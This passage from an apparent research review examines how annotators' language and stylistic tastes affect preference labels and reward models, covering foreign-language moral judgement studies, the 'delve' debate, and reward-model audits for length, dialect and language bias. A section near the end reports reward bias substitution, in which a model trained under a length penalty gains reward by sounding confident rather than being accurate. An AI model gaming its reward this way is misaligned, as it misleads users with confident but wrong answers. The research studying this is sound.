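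Occasional misreading could also produce this pattern. If the person in the example answered a quarter of the dilemmas at random, the rejection rates would become 80% and 57.5%, and U would fall to about 0.23 and D to about 0.74. Hayakawa asked participants a comprehension question and had them translate one dilemma. These checks would have identified people who understood very little, but not someone who misread a few of the 20 dilemmas.

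These experiments also did not reproduce the original effect. In dilemmas where rules and consequences conflicted, people accepted the harm equally often in both languages. Hayakawa suggests this might be because the dilemmas were different or because people saw many of them together.

### How large and reliable the effect is

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find a small average effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 people and found a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference was 0.32 for personal dilemmas like the footbridge, 0.11 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.12 for judgements of everyday behaviour. The last two were not reliably different from zero.

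*Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) combined 91 experiments, about four-fifths on moral dilemmas and the rest on risky choices. Using a second language multiplied the odds of the utilitarian or less biased choice by 1.34. If 20% of people would push the man in their first language, 25% would do so in a second. In the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, the odds rose by a factor of about 3.6.

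Results varied so much across the experiments in this meta-analysis that its average is a poor guide to the result of any new one. Del Maschio and colleagues estimate that 95% of similar future studies would have an odds ratio between 0.29 and 6.11. An odds ratio in that range would change a rate of 20% to anywhere from 7% to 60%.

Proficiency may explain some of this variation. Costa and colleagues found that using a second language raised the share who chose to push the man by 32 percentage points among people with below-average proficiency and by 20 points among the rest. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also found a weaker effect among people who rated their second-language reading more highly. But Del Maschio and colleagues found that proficiency, the age at which people learned the language, and the type of dilemma had no significant influence.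 Studies measured proficiency on different self-rated scales, which makes any real influence harder to detect.

Similarity between the two languages might also matter, but the meta-analyses disagree. Del Maschio and colleagues list the raw counts from Dylman and Champoux-Larsson's (2020) footbridge experiments in Scandinavia. These counts illustrate why proficiency and similarity are hard to separate.

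| First language | Second language | Self-rated proficiency (out of 10) | Pushed in first language | Pushed in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | French | 4.6 | 13% | 31% |
| Swedish | English | 7.6 | 14% | 15% |
| Swedish | Norwegian | 5.1 | 18% | 21% |
| Norwegian | Swedish | 6.2 | 19% | 16% |

Only French had a clear effect. It is less similar to Swedish than Norwegian is, and participants knew it less well than English. The Swedes rated their Norwegian only slightly higher than others rated their French, which suggests that similarity matters. The English result suggests that good command of a language, or constant exposure to it, can also remove the effect. The English result is more relevant to annotation, since many second-language annotators use English every day.

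*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026), the newest test, found no effect on moral decisions. It is a registered report, meaning that the researchers set out their methods and predictions before collecting the data. In the first study, 150 Americans who spoke Spanish as a second language judged 24 dilemmas in English or Spanish. Reading in Spanish multiplied the odds of a utilitarian choice by 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 1.38. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but also just includes the meta-analytic average of 1.34, so the study is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. A second study, with 121 people and dilemmas from Hayakawa's experiments, found no significant effect of language on U or D, but people with weaker Spanish had lower D scores.

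Language did affect how people reached their decisions. In the first study, Spanish readers were less confident, took almost twice as long to reconsider (16.6 seconds on average, against 9.0) and reversed their initial answers more often. In the second study, Spanish readers also took longer but were not significantly less confident or more likely to change their minds.

Hu and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured positive results, and they cite other studies that found no effect or a reversed one. Del Maschio and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of this bias, but they included only published articles. The evidence seems to best support a small second-language effect on judgements of vivid personal dilemmas, mostly among less proficient readers.

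### From dilemmas to preference labels

None of these studies measured preference labels or safety ratings, so any effect on reward models is conjecture. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers about a tax form doesn't face a moral dilemma like whether to push someone off a bridge. Even when a user asks for moral advice, the annotator judges how well each answer handles the question, and may prefer a careful answer whose conclusion they reject. The closest evidence is probably the work on everyday behaviour, where Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect of using a second language.

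Annotators also differ from the participants in these experiments. Developers often select people with good English, which should reduce the effect if proficiency matters. Annotators also make many judgements in a row, and the effect on sacrificial choices was absent in the experiments where Hayakawa and Hu and colleagues gave people 20 or more dilemmas. Written guidelines might reduce the effect further. Stating a rule in the guidelines should help if second-language readers forget it more easily, but may not help as much if they feel less strongly about breaking it. When the guidelines don't cover a moral question, annotators have to rely on intuition.

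If the effect did carry over, it would matter mainly where annotators were almost evenly divided. Suppose that 48% of first-language readers prefer an answer that recommends breaking a promise to help several people, and that reading in a second language multiplies the odds of preferring it by 1.34. About 55% of second-language readers would then prefer it, as would about 52% of a pool split equally between the two groups. Under the ideal policy described earlier, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the trained model would recommend breaking the promise 31% of the time with first-language labels and 66% with the mixed pool's labels. If only 20% of first-language readers preferred that answer, most of the mixed pool would still reject it, and the trained model would almost never give it with either set of labels.

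In the study by Hu and colleagues, second-language readers took longer to decide and sometimes changed their answers on reflection. Annotators paid by the task have a reason not to spend that extra time, so a label they give in haste might differ from the one they would have settled on after more thought.

A direct test would recruit bilingual people, measure their proficiency and randomly assign them to judge the same pairs of chatbot answers in their first or second language. To separate the effect of using a second language from the effect of a particular language, such as English, it would include native speakers of each of two languages who speak the other as a second language, as in the second experiment of Costa and colleagues. Some pairs would concern sacrificial choices and some everyday dishonesty, with factual questions as a control. Half the participants in each language would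 receive guidelines that state the relevant moral rule, and the other half would choose the better answer without guidelines. Questions about what each answer recommends would identify misreadings.

The researchers would need about 1,100 independent judgements in each language for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in one kind of choice. They could then train one reward model on the first-language labels and another on the second-language labels, using the same text for both, and compare their scores on new pairs. Training several models on random halves of the first-language labels would show how much the scores differ by chance.

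## What wording raters reward, and whether it explains words such as "delve"

The way an answer is written can sway annotators even when they read it in their first language. Researchers have tested this by changing an answer's tone, grammar or vocabulary while trying to keep its content the same. Their results help assess a popular theory that chatbots overuse the word "delve" because African annotators use it.

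### Assertive and complex answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. The researchers used a hidden instruction to make four sets of answers tentative, assertive, simple or complex, and gave no such instruction for a fifth set. One group of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 answers for overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. All were native English speakers.

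The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which crowdworkers and researchers found a factual error.

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Tentative | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors, although they were told to look facts up. They did worst on assertive answers, where they reported about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did, compared with more than half as many on tentative answers. Complex language made little difference to the number they reported.

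The content varied somewhat between styles because the models wrote new answers for each one. Tentative answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also checked only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between the error rates they found, 12.5% and 24.6%, could be due to chance. But if anything the tentative answers were more accurate, so accuracy can't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in them.

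More assertive answers also received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did more complex ones (0.53). These correlations don't establish the direction of the effect, since readers may perceive a good answer as more assertive.

Raters' overall impression of an answer seems to affect how they judge its details. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired answers with the wrong prompts. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, which the mismatch could not have caused.

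Some early evidence suggests that training strengthens the preference for assertiveness. Llama 2's chat model, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

Every rater was a native speaker, so the experiment shows that people can overlook errors in confident prose even when they have no difficulty with the language. It didn't test whether second-language readers overlook more or fewer errors.

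### Factual errors against bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested more directly how raters respond to writing that looks like a learner's. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the answers by hand where necessary. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others imitated English learners with spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer to a question about dealing with stress contained major factual errors and recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Another gave sound advice in the style of an intermediate learner, beginning "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

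The raters were 377 crowdworkers in the United States and 20 experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91% of the time.

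| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Correct, with grammar errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

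These ratings imply that crowdworkers would choose a long answer with several major errors over a correct short one about 58% of the time, and that experts would choose the correct short answer about 69% of the time. Content could explain part of this difference, because a 50-word answer has room for fewer suggestions and some raters may have wanted more advice.

The crowdworkers also rated answers with major factual errors slightly above answers with grammar errors, but the 10-point gap implies a split of 51 to 49, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that they hardly distinguished between the two, while experts would choose the ungrammatical but correct answer about 78% of the time. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so their ratings are much less precise, but their preference is probably too strong to be chance.

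Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963). Experts rated the language of answers with major factual errors at 1010, close to the 992 for ungrammatical answers and well below the 1109 for correct ones. Here too, the raters' overall impression of an answer seems to have affected their judgement of its language.

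As a judge, GPT-4 penalised grammar errors much more heavily than people did. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 ranked ungrammatical answers below those with major factual errors. Both models are old, but the result shows that replacing human labels with a model's judgements doesn't necessarily make training more tolerant of learners' English. GPT-4 also wrote the mistakes in the test answers, and real learners may make different ones.

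### Where the "delve" theory came from

Raters may also favour particular words. In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham described an unsolicited email that contained the word "delve". According to Pulse Nigeria, he called the word "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". Many Nigerians objected that they used it routinely.

The Nigerian author Elnathan John pointed out that colonial schooling had forced English on people who were now hearing that "no one used basic words like 'delve' in real life". Another reply, quoted by TheCable, proposed that people who learn English mainly from print use "written-first" words when they write. *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, an essay by a Nigerian writer in Flaming Hydra, also conjectures that the country's taste for ornate language is connected with print culture. The suspicion had practical consequences for some people. According to BusinessDay,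 the journalist Ruona Meyer wrote that a brother was being accused of using ChatGPT in postgraduate assignments.

Later that month, the journalist Alex Hern linked the word to annotation in a *Guardian* column about how cheap, outsourced labour in Africa was shaping AI English. Willison (2024) summarised the argument in a blog post, writing that companies such as OpenAI often send annotation work to countries like Nigeria, where wages are low and many people have excellent English. According to this argument, formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary, and annotators could pass it on to models by rewarding answers that use it.

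A different version of the theory attributes the word to pretraining rather than to annotators. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes a common belief that models picked up Nigerian usage from the web text they were trained on.

Graham's critics were writing before Hern's column and were not discussing annotation. Their replies are good evidence that "delve" is an ordinary word to many Nigerians. But for Hern's theory to be right, African annotators must also have supplied a substantial share of the feedback and preferred answers containing the word, since a preference label includes none of the annotator's own words.

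There is little evidence about who supplied the feedback. Among the InstructGPT annotators who gave a nationality, only one was African, and far more were Filipino or Bangladeshi. ChatGPT's annotators may have had a different mix of nationalities, and the "written-first" explanation could also apply to Filipinos and Bangladeshis.

### Searching for "delve" in Nigerian English

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, and appeared 183 times per million words in abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5. Juzek and Ward then looked for the overused words in different varieties of English.

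They then searched the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any variety of English. Most of these collections contain only about a million words. A word that people use once per million words would be missing from a collection that size more than a third of the time, so the search could easily have missed a moderate regional difference. It is better evidence against a very large one, because if people in some country used "delves" as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did, a million words of their writing would contain about 180 examples.

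Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in written Nigerian English as in a US sample. But the Nigerian figure is based on five pairs of adjacent words that include "delve", out of about 400,000. Each use of a word normally appears in two pairs, so the sample probably contained only about three uses. Chooi draws no firm conclusion from these counts.

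The words that ChatGPT overuses have also changed faster than a dialect would. Juzek and Ward found that "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words with ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 with the later GPT-4o-mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have acted against "delve", or annotators may have come to dislike it. Neither possibility explains the rise of "underscores", and a preference for Nigerian English doesn't obviously do so either.

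### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

In the main experiment, Chooi looked beyond single words. Scale AI's annotation platform, Remotasks, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 before the cutoff, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. If Nigerian annotators worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1, post-training might have brought only Llama 2 closer to Nigerian English. Chooi infers that they worked only on the earlier model from Scale AI's wide use in the industry and Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company.

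The models answered the same prompts before and after post-training. Chooi then compared how often each pair of adjacent words appeared in the answers, in a Nigerian sample and in a US sample. Chooi measured the differences using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
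|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before post-training | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, after | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, before post-training | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, after | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Post-training moved Llama 2 away from both US and Nigerian English, but only half as far from Nigerian English. It moved Llama 3.1 slightly further from Nigerian English than from US English. After post-training, Llama 2 also tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's". Chooi connects this with the formal English that Nigerian schools teach.

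The two models were already closer to the Nigerian sample before post-training, by a margin several times larger than the later changes. Annotators can't have caused that margin, and it more likely arose because the two samples contain different kinds of writing, a limitation that Chooi acknowledges. If the Nigerian sample has more formal, explanatory prose, any training that made Llama 2 more formal would make it seem more Nigerian. Meta may also have changed its instructions, its demonstrations and much else between the two releases.

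Llama 3.1's use of "delve" fits the theory poorly. After post-training, the word appeared in 12 word pairs in Llama 3.1's answers and 7 in Llama 2's, in samples of similar size. There is thus no sign that use of the word fell after Nigerian annotators had supposedly gone, though the counts are very small and Meta could have reused earlier annotations.

Chooi proposes repeating the comparison with Kenyan and Philippine English. Remotasks closed in Kenya but stayed open in the Philippines, so a shift away from Kenyan English but not Philippine English would be harder to explain as a general change in tone.

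### Choosing between abstracts

Hern's theory also depends on annotators preferring text that contains the overused words. To test this, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write pairs of short scientific abstracts, one with at least three of their 21 words and one with none. They asked 201 people in India which abstract they preferred. In the 607 choices left after exclusions, participants picked the abstracts without the words slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.174).

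In half the pairs, one abstract had a form of "delve" in its first sentence, and participants rejected that abstract about 58% of the time. They showed no clear preference in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. The method may also have produced worse abstracts, because ChatGPT had to fit in words such as "surpasses" even when the research had not surpassed anything.

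Juzek and Ward (2025) began their next experiment, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, by measuring which words post-training makes more common. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and had each continue the text. The Base version had only been pretrained, while the Instruct version had also been post-trained. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2.

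This comparison is strong evidence that models pick up the vocabulary during post-training, but it doesn't show that preference labels are the cause. Post-training also uses demonstrations, which can teach a model words directly. Juzek and Ward consider preference labels the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other steps lead to overused words. Llama 3 learned from its labels through *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

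Juzek and Ward then had the Instruct version write 500 variants of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each variant by adding up how much more common each of its words had become, so "nuanced" added 8.3 points. They removed variants containing any of the 21 words from their earlier study, including "delve". From the rest they chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring variant of the same abstract. The high-scoring variants averaged 105 words and the low-scoring ones 104.

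Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in the Global South, from countries where English is an official language or widely used. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded 187 of them (46.8%), mostly for failing attention checks. The rest made 4,039 choices, and 52.4% of these favoured the variant with more of the overused words.

By the main statistical test, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if raters had no preference. But the test treated every choice as independent, although each remaining participant made about 19. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its published test compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%, the value that would mean no preference. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95%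 interval from 49.3% to 55.5%. A small preference for the overused words is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

The results also reversed when the high-scoring variant contained "nuanced". Participants chose that variant 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The overall average implies that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Use of "nuanced" had increased more than that of any other word, so if annotators' preferences caused the increase, participants might have been expected to like it. Perhaps they recognised it as typical of AI, as the Indian participants may have done with "delve". Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and want more data before relying on it.

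### Dialect, age and skimming

If the preference is real, human feedback could well be a source of the vocabulary, because training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. But even a firmly established 52.4% would not show that annotators' dialect was responsible. Juzek and Ward had no comparison group in Britain or the United States, where people might have made the same choices. Their earlier Indian participants can't serve as one because they read different abstracts with different words. The new abstracts also left out "delve", so the experiment provides no direct evidence about that word.

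Age is another possible explanation. The 400 participants were 30 years old on average, and Juzek and Ward note that annotators tend to be young. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so younger readers in any country might like them more than older readers do.

Participants may also have skimmed. A scientific abstract on an unfamiliar subject is hard to assess, and a word like "underscore" can make it seem more expert. Juzek and Ward excluded only choices that took less than 40% of the estimated minimum reading time. For a pair totalling 1,500 characters, that minimum is about 38 seconds, so a choice made in 16 seconds would have counted. Wu and Aji's American crowdworkers and the native speakers in Hosking's experiment, who were not using African English, also relied on how a text was written when its content was hard to check.

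New experiments with "delve" may now mostly measure suspicion of AI. Older judgements would be more useful, such as those from PRISM, whose participants scored chatbot answers before the argument about the word began. Researchers could check whether participants from Africa gave higher scores to answers with the overused words, although the words may be too rare in those answers for a small preference to show.

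## Audits of reward models for length, dialect and language bias

Raters' tastes in wording affect a finished language model only if the reward model learns them. Researchers can check a reward model for such preferences even when they know nothing about its annotators. In an *audit*, they give a trained reward model pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as length or dialect, and compare the scores. Most audits show which features a reward model favours, but not how annotators' proficiency contributed or how a language model trained on those scores would write.

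### How an audit works

An auditor could pad the plain density answer from the earlier example without changing the explanation: "Ice floats because water expands as it freezes, which is to say that it takes up more room, and this in turn makes ice less dense than the water around it." Suppose a reward model scores the original 2.1 and the padded version 2.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.4 is a prediction that about 60% of annotators would choose the padded version. If padding raises the score across a hundred questions, the reward model probably favours it in general.

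Changing only one feature of a text is difficult because the language model that usually does the rewriting may also smooth the phrasing or drop a fact. Some auditors therefore have the model rewrite each text to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other, since both carry similar traces of rewriting.

Other audits use questions with a known answer. The auditors lengthen the correct response, or rewrite it in another dialect or language, and check whether the reward model still scores it above a wrong one.

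### Early findings on length

Length was one of the first features researchers examined. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that longer responses tended to win in preference datasets and earn higher rewards, and that RLHF made models' responses longer.

One early remedy for faulty rewards was to train several reward models and combine their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately. But language models could still earn high rewards without improving, because all the members made similar errors.

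*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the members' average reward. Averaging cancels the members' independent errors but not a bias they all share. Majority votes among annotators don't remove shared biases either.

### Jargon, lists and padding in the training data

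In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to trace such biases back to the training data. They audited four reward models for bias toward five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses to 100 questions, using the double rewriting described above. Three people then judged each pair. The researchers also tested three commercial language models as judges.

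The reward models tested preferred the padded response about 60% of the time and the response with a list almost 90% of the time. People liked lists too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. They disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

All four reward models were trained on the same public set of comparisons, released by the company Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these comparisons. When only one of the two responses contained a list, that response won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn both preferences from these labels.

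The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their data, but part of the apparent exaggeration may arise because they recorded only which response scored higher, not by how much. Suppose that in every pair, 54.4% of people prefer the version with jargon, all else equal. A reward model that learned this rate perfectly would score the jargon version about 0.18 higher each time, so that version would win 100% of the pairs. A majority vote of three people would favour it in only 57%. The model's ranking would therefore differ from the vote in 43% of pairs, even though the model had not exaggerated the preference.

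The direction of the difference is harder to explain away. Averaged over the five features, more of a feature correlated with higher scores from the reward models (0.36) but slightly lower approval from people (−0.12).

The audit's raters were not the annotators whose choices trained the reward models. For four of the five features, the raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain who had passed a screening test for AI work. The Skywork collection merges several datasets, and models wrote or ranked the responses in some of them. A gap between the reward models and the raters could therefore come from differences between the raters' preferences and those in the training data, as well as from a mistake in learning.

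Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the biases with more training data. They took comparisons in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the winner. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For lists and flattery it rose by about 4 points each, because the reward models had not originally favoured these features more than people did.

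This method always adds the feature to the worse answer, which could teach a reward model that length itself is a fault. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) describes a more balanced set of extra pairs, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. Training on them reduced the reward model's length bias, and the language model trained on its scores gave more concise answers.

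### Why newer reward models mark down wordy answers

The direction of length bias has since changed in some tests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184, then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

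| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The oldest model scored highest on verbose solutions because it favored longer text, not because it was good at mathematics. It usually picked the correct solution when that solution was much longer than the incorrect one, but it did no better than chance when the two were about equally long.

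The four newer models distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones much more reliably, but padding made them less accurate. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. On some problems, the newer models score a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one.

On RewardBench 2, a standard test that covers many kinds of request, all four newer models still tended to give longer responses higher scores, so they don't appear to penalise length in general. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model. Longer responses in that test may contain more useful content, whereas the expanded mathematics solutions mostly repeated themselves. The newer models may have learned to penalise padding, at least in mathematics, while still rewarding length elsewhere.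 A small model expanding a solution to almost three times its length may also introduce mistakes, which a good reward model should mark down.

The reversal makes it risky to infer annotators' preferences from a current reward model. A developer can collect labels from people who like long answers, then filter or supplement the data until the reward model scores short ones higher.

### What happens after a correction

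Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that requires no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged these vectors over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of verbosity. They then removed that direction from every response:

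corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the response's vector, p is the verbosity direction scaled to length 1, and p · h measures how far h points in that direction. After the correction, the Allen Institute model chose the verbose correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its accuracy on concise solutions barely changed. The DeBERTa model fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to chance, once it could no longer use length as a clue.

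On RewardBench 2, though, the same correction strengthened the link between length and reward in the Allen Institute model, from 0.37 to 0.44. This could be an improvement or a new bias, depending on whether the longer responses deserved their higher scores.

Some questions call for long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that corrections that treat length as always irrelevant make reward models less accurate. They compared an ordinary reward model with two existing corrections. One balances the training data so that the winning response is shorter than the losing one as often as it is longer. The other, Odin, trains separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score. Their own adaptive method keeps both scores and learns from each prompt how much length should count.

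| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Length score discarded (Odin) | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if people chose the longer answer, whether or not the question needed a long one. Any correction that weakens a reward model's preference for length will tend to increase its errors on these pairs and reduce them on pairs where people chose the shorter answer. The jump in errors on length-sensitive pairs from 19.5% to about 45% is therefore weak evidence that the corrections made the model worse at judging answers to questions that call for detail.

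The three-to-four-point fall in overall accuracy is more informative, but accuracy here means agreement with the annotators' choices. If some annotators chose long answers merely because they looked thorough, a reward model that ignored length would match their choices less often but could still measure quality better.

Bu and colleagues also trained language models on the four rewards. The reward trained on balanced data produced answers that were, on average, less than half as long as those from the ordinary reward and much shorter than before RLHF. GPT-4o, used as the judge, preferred the balanced model's answers 25% of the time and the ordinary model's 45%, with ties for the rest. The adaptive model won 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary model and lost 28%. These comparisons would favour the adaptive method if GPT-4o itself prefers longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found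 that the language models they tested as judges, including GPT-4o, differed from people most on length and vagueness.

Correcting one feature can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so ordinary RLHF was not the cause.

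The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*. A language model can raise its reward by writing more, sounding more confident or being right. If writing more no longer raises the reward, training relies more on the other two, and sounding confident is often easier than being right. The Skywork reward model also favored confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made all five of their reward models less likely to choose it, by 22.6 points on average. Pressure to be brief may also have contributed by leaving the model less room for caveats or for working out an answer.

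An audit of a corrected reward model could easily miss bias that the correction has shifted elsewhere. The audit uses a fixed set of texts, but training moves the language model towards texts that get unusually high rewards, which may be rare or absent in that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit's texts can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias, even if the auditors know the true quality of every text. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases, and none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two language models or select among their outputs, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length.

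### African American Language

Auditors test for dialect bias by comparing two versions of a text with the same meaning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own grammar. For example, a sentence can omit "is" where mainstream American English requires it. Its speakers are fluent, but a reader who doesn't know the dialect may take its features for mistakes.

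The researchers began with 2,985 prompts from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, each with a better and a worse response. They removed programming questions, because translation could break the code, which left 1,843 prompts. Software then converted the prompts and responses into African American Language, using ten grammar rules and a separate set of rules for spelling words to reflect their pronunciation.

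All 17 reward models identified the better response less often after the dialect conversion. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the new errors concerned safety. When a prompt asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal higher. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the responses changed dialect too, the same model gave the higher score to a response that supplied a PIN.

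The reward models also scored the mainstream version of a response higher than the version converted to African American Language, even when the user's prompt was in that dialect. Training on these rewards would push a chatbot to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues did not train a chatbot to confirm this, and some speakers might want mainstream answers anyway. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

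The low rewards might reflect awkward text produced by the automatic conversion as well as the dialect itself. People who knew the dialect rated the software's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. In one converted response, the assistant asks a user to "uploat" blood test results.

Results for human-written text are consistent with that doubt. The researchers tested reward models on 2,365 tweets and passages of transcribed speech in African American Language, each paired with a mainstream English version written by a person. Nine models favoured African American Language, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot answers, so the models may have scored them erratically. The bias against the dialect is well established for the converted text but uncertain for what its speakers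 write.

Reward models that penalise a missing "is" in African American Language might also penalise a learner who writes "ice less dense than water". Mire and colleagues did not test learners' English, but this is plausible because GPT-4 judged ungrammatical answers harshly in the earlier experiment.

### Other languages

Audits in other languages show a similar loss of accuracy. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, then had people check the translations and remove faulty items. They tested several kinds of reward model, and all did worse than in English, by up to 13%.

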